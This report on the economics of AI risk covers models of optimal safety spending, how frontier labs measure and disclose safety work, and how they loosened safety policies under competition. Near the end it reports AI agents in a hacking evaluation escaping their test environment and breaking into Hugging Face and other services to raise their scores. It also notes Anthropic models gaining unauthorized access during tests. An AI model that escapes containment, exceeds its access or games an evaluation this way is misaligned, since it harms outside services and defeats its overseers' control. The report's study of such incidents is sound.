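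American policymakers value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, it comes to about 5% of GDP a year.

That sum assumes that money could remove the whole risk. In Jones's full model, society spends more on reducing the risk until another dollar spent that way would do only as much good as a dollar of ordinary consumption. The main example has a 1% chance of extinction over ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending 10% of GDP a year for the decade would remove half of the rest. The best amount to spend is then about 16% of GDP a year.

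Klement's *Preventing the terminator scenario* lists several of Jones's other results. The best amount falls to 8.3% if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if money can address only 20% of the risk. Counting the welfare of future generations raises it to 29.5%. The best amount would be zero if the risk were a fifth as large as in the main example, or spending a fifth as effective, because even the first dollar would do less good than ordinary consumption.

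Jones also ran the model with many random combinations of these assumptions. The justified spending averaged 8% of GDP, which Jones called "stunning", according to DT Next. Most combinations justified spending at least 1%. One percent of American GDP is more than $300 billion a year, far more than the world spends on AI safety.

The least certain assumption is how much safety the money would buy. Nobody has measured this, and a sudden increase in spending could run into a shortage of researchers and good ideas. The case for spending something is stronger than the case for any particular percentage, because it holds if there is even a modest risk and a reasonably effective way to reduce it.

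Even if 8% is right, a single country has reason to spend less. In a May 2026 speech, Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, argued that governments as well as markets tend to spend too little on preventing extinction (Australian Treasury, 2026). Much of the benefit goes to people in other countries and people not yet born, who don't pay taxes to the government that does the spending.

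### Learning about harms before it is too late

Jones assumes that society knows the risk in advance, whereas *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns over time whether a productive new technology is dangerous. Once harm appears, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot go back to the old one.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that if it is, there is a 50% chance each year that the danger becomes apparent. After one year without trouble, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 11%, and after two years to 6%. Society does best to adopt slowly at first, starting in industries where harm would be small, and to speed up as its confidence grows. It loses some output in the early years, but fewer industries are stuck with the technology if it turns out to be dangerous.

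When a technology improves faster, it can be worth adopting even more slowly. In this model, the harm grows with the technology's productivity, and the total cost of irreversible harm is its initial annual cost divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. With a discount rate of 5%, harm that starts at $1 billion a year costs $33 billion in total if it grows at 2% a year, and $50 billion if it grows at 3%. Adopting the technology a month earlier still brings only one month's extra output.

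Gans (2024) finds, however, that the case for faster adoption is generally stronger when people can discover a harm only by using the technology, especially if society can reverse course. For example, society would learn little about how often chatbots give bad legal advice if it delayed using them, and a company can withdraw one that gives bad advice. Slow early adoption makes more sense for harms that nobody could undo, particularly if tests or limited trials can reveal them first.

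*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes limiting how fast a technology spreads and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. Such a limit performs well in the worst case even if the regulator doesn't know how society will learn about the harm. It also gives people time to reduce the harm, for example by writing laws or doing safety research.

### Could faster growth reduce the total risk?

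Caution looks less safe if the world is already dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of extinction each year at its present level of technology, and would be safer at a more advanced level. The total risk of extinction before reaching that level is 9.5% if it takes 100 years and 4.9% if it takes 50. If humanity stays at its present level, it will eventually go extinct.

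Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the future to be safer because richer societies can afford more safety. Let *A* be the highest level of consumption that technology allows, and let *x* be the fraction of it that society chooses to have after paying for safety and banning risky activities. The hazard rate is

*δ = kA^α x^β*

where *k* is a constant and *β* is larger than *α*. Suppose that *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If *A* doubles and society halves *x*, people consume as much as before, but the hazard rate is half as high. A growing economy can therefore become safer without anyone consuming less. It also has more reason to, since rich people in this model, as in Jones's, value their lives more relative to extra consumption. If that value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the hazard rate first rises and then falls as society grows richer.

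Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, objected to an early version of this argument. A participant in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes his complaint that the argument treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. Competing countries and firms may not buy the safety they could afford together, and growth does not solve that problem by itself.

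The argument also applies to technology as a whole, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how it can fail when only some technologies speed up. In one of their examples, dangerous technology advances faster than before while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Faster progress in AI capability, with safety research and legislation moving at their old pace, is closer to this example than to balanced growth.

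Faster growth may not reduce total risk if the danger comes from each new discovery rather than from the time spent at a given level of technology. If ten experiments each carry a 1% risk, doing them twice as fast leaves the total risk the same. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this distinction to AI. Training a stronger model adds a risk that does not depend on speed, while keeping a model in use adds risk every month, so slowing down without doing anything else raises the total risk.

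The result is different if the lab uses the extra time for safety research. Gan considers a lab that first does only safety research and then follows its normal development path while using any spare computing power for safety. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75%, the same starting figure as in Gan's race model, to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years, and get nothing in the first two.

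*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025, revised version) finds that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping technological progress altogether, but a much weaker one for accelerating AI in particular.

### When should society launch superintelligence?

Bostrom's calculation is about people alive today, who on average have about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's annual risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately with a chance *x* of killing everyone would raise average life expectancy if

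*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure assumes that the only alternative is never to launch. Waiting is usually better when the risk is high and safety research is making progress. Let *m₀* be the annual death rate before launch, *m₁* the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the annual rate at which research reduces the risk. Average life expectancy is highest if society launches when the risk has fallen to

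*(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)*

Until then, another year of research prevents more deaths from AI than occur during the extra year of waiting. Bostrom sets *m₀* at 2.5%. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, society should launch when the risk is down to 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that takes about nine years. If research instead halves the risk every year, society should wait about four years, until the risk is 3%. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, society should launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk too little.

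A death rate of 2.5% a year overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom derives it by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years that people have left on average, but most of those deaths will come late. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.75% of people die each year. If we use that rate and research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, society should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, rather than the 19% that a 2.5% death rate implies. The death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, so the right rate for a long wait is somewhere between 0.75% and 2.5%.

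Bostrom's more detailed models add a preference for benefits that come sooner, a better quality of life after the launch, and the possibility that an extra year matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. These additions usually change the best delay by years, not decades. The timing of the delay matters more. Researchers may learn fastest once they can study the finished system, so Bostrom recommends moving quickly until it exists and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

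Old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who was 58 at the time, disagreed in *Full speed ahead*. He called it abhorrent to argue for acceleration in present circumstances and feared that AI would kill him before he reached 65. He accepts that time matters to people his age but expects that rushing would shorten their lives.

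### What the two sides disagree about

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and including them can reverse the conclusion. If humanity could flourish for another million years, a one-year delay would shorten that future by a millionth, while one percentage point of extinction risk would shorten it by a hundredth on average. Someone who gives all those years equal weight should accept a delay of up to 10,000 years to remove that one point of risk.

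Jones's work seems to contradict this. If *γ* is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption and longer lives, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would also live longer. But that figure comes from comparing using AI now with never using it. If people could have the same long lives a few decades later at much lower risk, concern for future generations would again favour waiting. The size of the benefits therefore matters less than whether there is a safer way to get them.

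Supporters of speed tend to think no such route exists, or that it closes quickly. Researchers may need advanced systems before they can make them safe, and Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as by moving development to less careful countries or becoming permanent. Opponents think safety research can make real progress first, or that the danger is so great that even a slow and unreliable route is better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, consider disaster nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon, which would put the risk above even Bostrom's 97% limit.

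### Why a firm's answer differs from society's

A firm can agree with all of society's estimates of the benefits and risks and still reach the opposite decision. Suppose everyone agrees that releasing an AI model a year early would bring Americans $400 billion in benefits and add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of human extinction. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the added risk costs them $3.4 trillion. Americans should reject the early release even if they ignore everyone in other countries.

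The firm expects $20 billion in profit from the early release. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the added risk has an expected cost to shareholders of only $1 billion. Counting the lives of 1,000 owners and managers at the same $10 million each raises that expected cost by $10 million. The firm therefore releases the model, even though its leaders want to live and believe the same figures as everyone else.

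Competition widens the gap between the risk reduction that would justify a delay for people alive today and the reduction labs would require. On Bostrom's figures, people alive today should accept a month's delay if it reduces the cumulative hazard by about 0.2 percentage points. In Gan's race model, three competing labs would reject the same delay unless it reduced the hazard by more than 8.3 points, about 40 times as much.

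The people who run AI companies may also be unusually willing to take risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that a few people with very low risk aversion will decide for everyone. In Jones's second model, someone with a *γ* near 1 would accept a 35% chance of extinction for 10% growth, while someone with a *γ* of 2 would accept only 4.9%. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, adds that selfish leaders should take bigger risks than humanity as a whole, even if they value their own survival, because they have no stake in later generations.

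Firms also profit from harms much smaller than extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy while earning money for the platforms.

A firm's own interests can also make it develop products too slowly. It keeps only part of the benefit of what it sells, so it may abandon a safe medical product that would save many lives but not repay the cost of development. Society would benefit from faster progress on that product, but the firm would need a larger reward to pursue it.

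## How much do AI firms spend on safety?

No frontier AI developer publishes a full figure for what it spends on safety. The partial figures range from about 1% to 20%, but they cover different kinds of work, and each is a share of a different total.

### The same budget at 3% and 30%

American accounting rules require listed companies to report their total spending on research and development. The rules do not define a category for safety, so each firm decides what to count as safety spending. The table shows a hypothetical AI developer that spends $10 billion a year. The last column gives a running total of the possible safety items, starting from the top row, as a share of the whole budget.

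| Item | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| **Research on controlling future models** | $300 million | 3% |
| **Tests for dangerous capabilities** | $200 million | 5% |
| **Security against theft of models** | $500 million | 10% |
| **Monitoring of users and AI agents** | $600 million | 16% |
| **Training models to follow instructions and avoid errors** | $1.4 billion | 30% |
| **Capability research** | $3 billion | |
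| **Serving customers** | $4 billion | |

The firm could truthfully report that it spends 3% on safety, counting only the first item, or 30%, counting the first five. If it leaves out the cost of serving customers and divides by the remaining $6 billion, these shares become 5% and 50%. The share could be smaller still if the firm reports computing power instead of money, because most of the spending on research on controlling future models may go to salaries. If only $60 million of that $300 million pays for computing, and the firm's whole computing bill is $6 billion, the research gets 1% of the computing.

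About half of the gap between 3% and 30% comes from training models to follow instructions and avoid errors. A firm would pay for some of this training anyway to win customers. Only the spending beyond that counts as safety investment, and a firm's accounts cannot show how large it is.

AI that does research makes it even harder to separate safety spending from capability spending. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and argues that such a system could also work on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The cost of building it could be counted as capability spending, safety spending or both.

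### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort over the next four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received close to that amount. Six anonymous people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, was far below the promised level. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but managers routinely refused this team's requests. Leike had written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five of the six said the problem grew worse after the board's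 failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That figure may not be directly comparable with the promised 20%, which was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, because the company's supply was growing quickly.

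Suppose OpenAI could use 100 units of computing a year when it made the promise, and that its supply then doubled annually. Over four years it would use 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 in all. If the promise meant 20 units every year, the team would get 80 units, or 5.3% of the total. If it meant 20 units spread over the four years, the team would get 1.3% of the total.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to interpret the promise. It might even have allowed OpenAI to provide 1% or 2% for three years and most of the computing in the fourth. If so, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise when it disbanded the team after ten months. There is strong evidence that the team got much less computing than it expected and needed, but weaker evidence that OpenAI missed a target it had clearly set.

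OpenAI later described the promise more broadly. After US senators asked about it in the summer of 2024, the company said that the 20% had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. The broader promise is much easier to keep, because tests and safeguards for products can count towards it. In the invented budget, all five items would count, rather than only the first.

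Another 20% figure appeared in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the company began monitoring its riskiest internal work more closely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the new system adds about a fifth to the computing power needed for the work it covers, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. If the covered work used a tenth of the company's computing power, the monitoring would add only about 2% to the total, so this figure does not show that OpenAI has kept its earlier promise. The monitoring is still a real sacrifice, as was the two-week pause in some training that OpenAI announced at the same time, though none of these percentages include the time lost to a pause.

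### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI, informing the public about them and arguing for regulation. He did not say how large the fraction was or whether it referred to spending, staff or time.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the most specific figure from any frontier developer. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* notes that the estimate covers July 13 to 20, so one large training run could have changed it considerably. The estimate also leaves out computing power used to serve customers. If research and development used half of Anthropic's computing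 power, safety work would have used about 3% of the total.

The 6% does not contradict Amodei's claim. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude Already Leads 26% of Anthropic's Internal AI R&D") reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share understates the effort. For example, a researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers uses almost no computing power. For the same reason, outsiders can't use the 6% to check whether the fraction is substantial.

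### Staff, papers and grants

Counting people avoids this problem. When OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, Kahn put its remaining staff at about 25. OpenAI had about 770 employees six months earlier, so the team made up roughly 3% of the company. The company had probably grown in those six months, which would make the team's share smaller, but this count leaves out people on other teams who also worked on safety.

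Headcounts can also change quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff who had worked on AGI safety were gone by August. Some of those who left were senior, including the co-founder John Schulman, and a headcount doesn't account for seniority.

Staff numbers will become a less informative measure of safety spending as AI does more of the work. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for closer checking, and only the 50 or so most serious are passed to a person. A company could do much more safety work of this kind without hiring anyone.

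Outsiders can count published papers more easily than they can measure spending. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. But a paper that took two people a month counts as much as one that took a large team a year, and much safety work never becomes a paper. The share of a firm's papers that are about safety can mislead even more, because firms keep valuable capability research secret. Suppose a firm publishes 100 papers a year, 20 of them about safety. If it stops publishing 60 of the others to keep them from rivals, safety's share rises from 20% to 50%, even though the firm is doing no more safety research than before.

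Grants to outside safety researchers have clear dollar amounts. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. But an announced sum may include a partner's money and may take years to reach researchers. It also excludes the company's internal safety work, which probably costs far more.

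### Paying for safety or for capability?

Even an accurate budget would not show whether the money made AI safer. Firms often point to improved scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's behaviour. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such scores reflect anything beyond general progress in AI.

The researchers first gathered the results of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. From these they calculated one capability score per model, and the scores explained about 71% of the variation in the results. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0% would mean they had no tendency to agree.

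Scores on MT-Bench, a test that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the correlation was 62.1%. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so MT-Bench was about as good a measure of capability as a typical capability test. A firm could raise its score by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

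A high correlation means that the firm would probably have got the higher score without spending anything extra on safety. The improvement may still have value, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, because a test that measured nothing would also have one. The two tests above are also easy to criticize on these grounds, because people naturally prefer answers from more capable models.

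Later work supports the paper's main distinction. In 2025 Ren and several of the same colleagues released MASK, a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that making a model safer can make it less accurate, which suggests that safety and capability do not always improve together. Neither publication repeats the original calculation on current models. The 2024 sample included models such as Llama-3 70B, which are far weaker than those of 2026, so the exact correlations may have changed.

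### What the AI Safety Index measures

Outsiders can also grade what firms do about safety instead of counting what they spend on it. The best-known attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. Grades range from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points).

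| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | 2.01 | D |
| **Meta** | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| **Z.ai** | D− | 0.88 | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− | 0.87 | F |
| **xAI** | F | 0.65 | F |
| **DeepSeek** | F | 0.47 | F |
| **Mistral** | F | 0.33 | F |

The last column comes closest to measuring safety investment, because it covers a company's technical safety research, its support for outside researchers, its monitoring of its own systems and its plan for preventing a catastrophe. But none of the index's 37 indicators is a figure for spending, staff or computing power, so a company could double its safety budget and keep the same grade.

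The grades also partly measure openness. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and they received the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more evidence to credit and is itself one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement about superintelligence, which depends more on its political position than on its safety work.

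The experts could weigh the evidence as they liked, so the small gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud means little. The large gap between the top three and the bottom three is more informative, especially where the experts found hardly anything to grade. They saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the break-in at Hugging Face and the monitoring that OpenAI introduced afterwards.

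### What firms would have to disclose

Two firms' figures would be comparable only if both counted the same activities, defined the total in the same way and covered the same period. Computing power is the most promising measure to start with. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Epoch AI, a research group, already estimates from outside how much computing power five large developers use for research and for running their models (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Such estimates could reveal that a firm had misstated its total, but dividing its research into safety and capability requires the firm's internal records.

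In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every computing job it runs in a database. Each entry would record the job's chip hours and details such as the type of chip, the model, the data and the person responsible. The company would convert hours on different chips to a common unit, label each job as capability work or something else, and publish the totals. In one of their hypothetical disclosures, capability research uses 66% of a company's computing power.

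Measures of safety spending are weakened by their reliance on labels, because a firm that wants to look careful has reason to call its work safety research, and more reason if a law limits capability research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) therefore proposes counting doubtful cases as capability work and not worrying about how to label jobs that use little computing power. This rule suits the paper's purpose of slowing AI progress by limiting capability research. Used to measure safety spending, it would give too low a figure, because it would exclude much of the work that serves both safety and capabilities and overlook research that depends mainly on people.

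Dean and Larsen think that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm that a company had cut capability research from 66% of its computing power to 20%. Such audits would be much less useful for checking safety research, which took about 6% of research computing at Anthropic.

Firms would also need to disclose where any additional computing power for safety came from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take it from either customers or capability research. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety knowledge more time to build up, while taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Two firms that both raised safety research from 5% to 10% of their computing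 power could therefore be making quite different sacrifices. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capability. A regulator that wanted to set a minimum share would then need to know how much of a firm's safety work also advanced capability.

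## What have AI firms done when safety and speed conflicted?

A firm's safety budget does not show what it will do when a safeguard is unfinished and a rival is about to release a model. Frontier developers have written rules for that situation and, since 2024, have loosened some of them. They have also held back models and paused training, sometimes while rivals carried on.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

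Anthropic's first safety framework, in September 2023, let the company loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the new wording, which was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company could lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act.

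Google DeepMind adopted a vaguer condition in February 2025. It wrote that its use of its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules, because its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant companies had them.

OpenAI followed in April 2025, announcing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its December 2023 framework had allowed it to release a model only if the risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place. Competition had grown since then. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model in January 2025 that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price, and Google had released a strong one in March.

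OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for adjusting the company's safety requirements in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival.

OpenAI's reason was that a rival's release could limit how much its own safeguards reduce the risk. This is plausible, because blocking a terrorist's request in ChatGPT prevents little if an unprotected model will provide the same help. But every developer could make the same argument. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 2% chance of a serious attack each year, and each of five other developers would add 0.2 points by relaxing its own safeguards. Together they would raise the chance to 3%. The condition about overall risk prevents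 this only if OpenAI considers how other firms will use similar exceptions. Keeping safeguards stronger than the rival's is also a weak limit when the rival has almost none. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

The three companies wrote these exceptions within six months of each other. OpenAI noted in its framework that its new safety reports paralleled those in Anthropic's updated policy, so its staff had read the document containing Anthropic's broader exception, though this does not prove they copied the exception. Firms that imitate each other's safety practices, as Anthropic's "race to the top" requires, can also copy the loopholes. None of the later decisions described here relied on OpenAI's clause.

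### Anthropic's revised policy

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and rewrote its policy. The table compares the version of May 2025 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Situation | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Security is not ready for a more capable model** | Pause training until it is ready | No general promise to pause |
| **Rivals lack comparable safeguards** | May lower safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and lobby for regulation | Keeps existing protections, with no promise to adopt the stronger ones it recommends for the industry |
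| **Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model** | Same rules as in other cases | Delays until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| **All close rivals have strong safeguards** | Same rules as in other cases | Delays until its own are at least as good |
| **Models that dramatically speed up AI research** | Must have security against theft by governments | Recommends this security for the whole industry |

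Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused alone, the world could become less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

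Anthropic was responding to competition it expected rather than to losses from a pause. It wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen and that it had introduced its current safeguards at reasonable cost, but it expected later ones to be much harder (Anthropic, 2026). A report by the research organization RAND had found that security against the most capable governments was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

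The announcement also gives reasons unrelated to rivals. Tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

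This ambiguity suggests a less flattering explanation. The old policy required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels if a model could replace one of its entry-level researchers. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) decided that its newest model was below this threshold but said that this was becoming increasingly difficult to establish with confidence. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one.

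The timing alone is weak evidence that Anthropic was avoiding an imminent requirement. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the change for about a year. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by the new model, although its decision about the threshold did not require one. Williams and Freund write that one of the company's own arguments for the revision was that burdensome thresholds had given it a reason not to declare that it had reached them.

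People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise its policy, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think it broke its commitments. He finds the Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, oversimplified but not wrong. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They came to see the revision more favourably because the company will now publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, but they still worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding similar reports.

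The biggest practical change is to Anthropic's default. The company previously started from strong safeguards and would have had to invoke an exception to lower them. Now it starts from weaker ones and adds more if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Its promises to delay therefore apply when competitive pressure is low or when every close rival is already careful. They do not cover a close race in which even one leading competitor is careless, where the race models predict the most danger. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

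### Shorter tests before release

Firms can also save time by testing less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but only days with the company's newer models. Some had less than a week to test its o3 model. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI published a revised risk framework shortly after these reports, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

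OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it was confident in its methods. In its revised framework, OpenAI also said it could now improve models often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies to check them. A small update may need less testing than a new model, so comparing six months with one week exaggerates the change.

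Short tests are more likely to miss some faults than others. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 hours of work on average. A 100-hour test has about a 10% chance of catching it, and a 5,000-hour test has about a 99% chance. A thousand copies of the model can complete those 5,000 hours in an afternoon by working for five hours each. But these five-hour runs won't reveal a fault that appears only after a model has worked on one task for 200 hours.

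OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff found new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests. This doesn't prove that the 2025 tests were too short, since the models were different, but it shows that efficient testing can miss failures that appear in longer use.

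Google had a related dispute in 2025 because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model internally. If so, the company delayed only the disclosure of its safety work.

### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other services. They were trying to score higher on the evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

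OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it was not monitoring the model that escaped. Monitoring uses computing power, so leaving some work unmonitored saved money or freed capacity for research. A firm without rivals might have made the same choice, because it would also have to pay for computing power.

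OpenAI then said on August 7 that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's framework, a model has such abilities if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

On August 18, OpenAI announced a partial pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this training stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Many other research jobs also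 had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety research first.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any model with critical abilities until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it in August. Some work on Astra went ahead under new security rules. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether those rules were the safeguards the framework required, and OpenAI itself made that judgment.

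Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. The company told reporters that the break-in had made its new safeguards more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it. OpenAI was also worried about Astra, which was not involved in the break-in.

Anthropic did not pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said on August 14 that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its models had also gained unauthorized access to systems during tests, after they were given internet access by mistake. OpenAI paused even though its closest rival continued and both companies were preparing to sell shares, which counts against the claim that competition makes it impossible for one firm to pause alone.

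But the pause may not have set OpenAI back much in the race. In Gan's race model, if a lab falls two weeks behind two otherwise equal rivals, its chance of winning drops by less than one percentage point, and OpenAI had stopped only some of its work. This is only a rough guide because the model's numbers are assumptions. Still, OpenAI's decision to stop part of its training for two weeks is poor evidence that it would stop all of it for six months.

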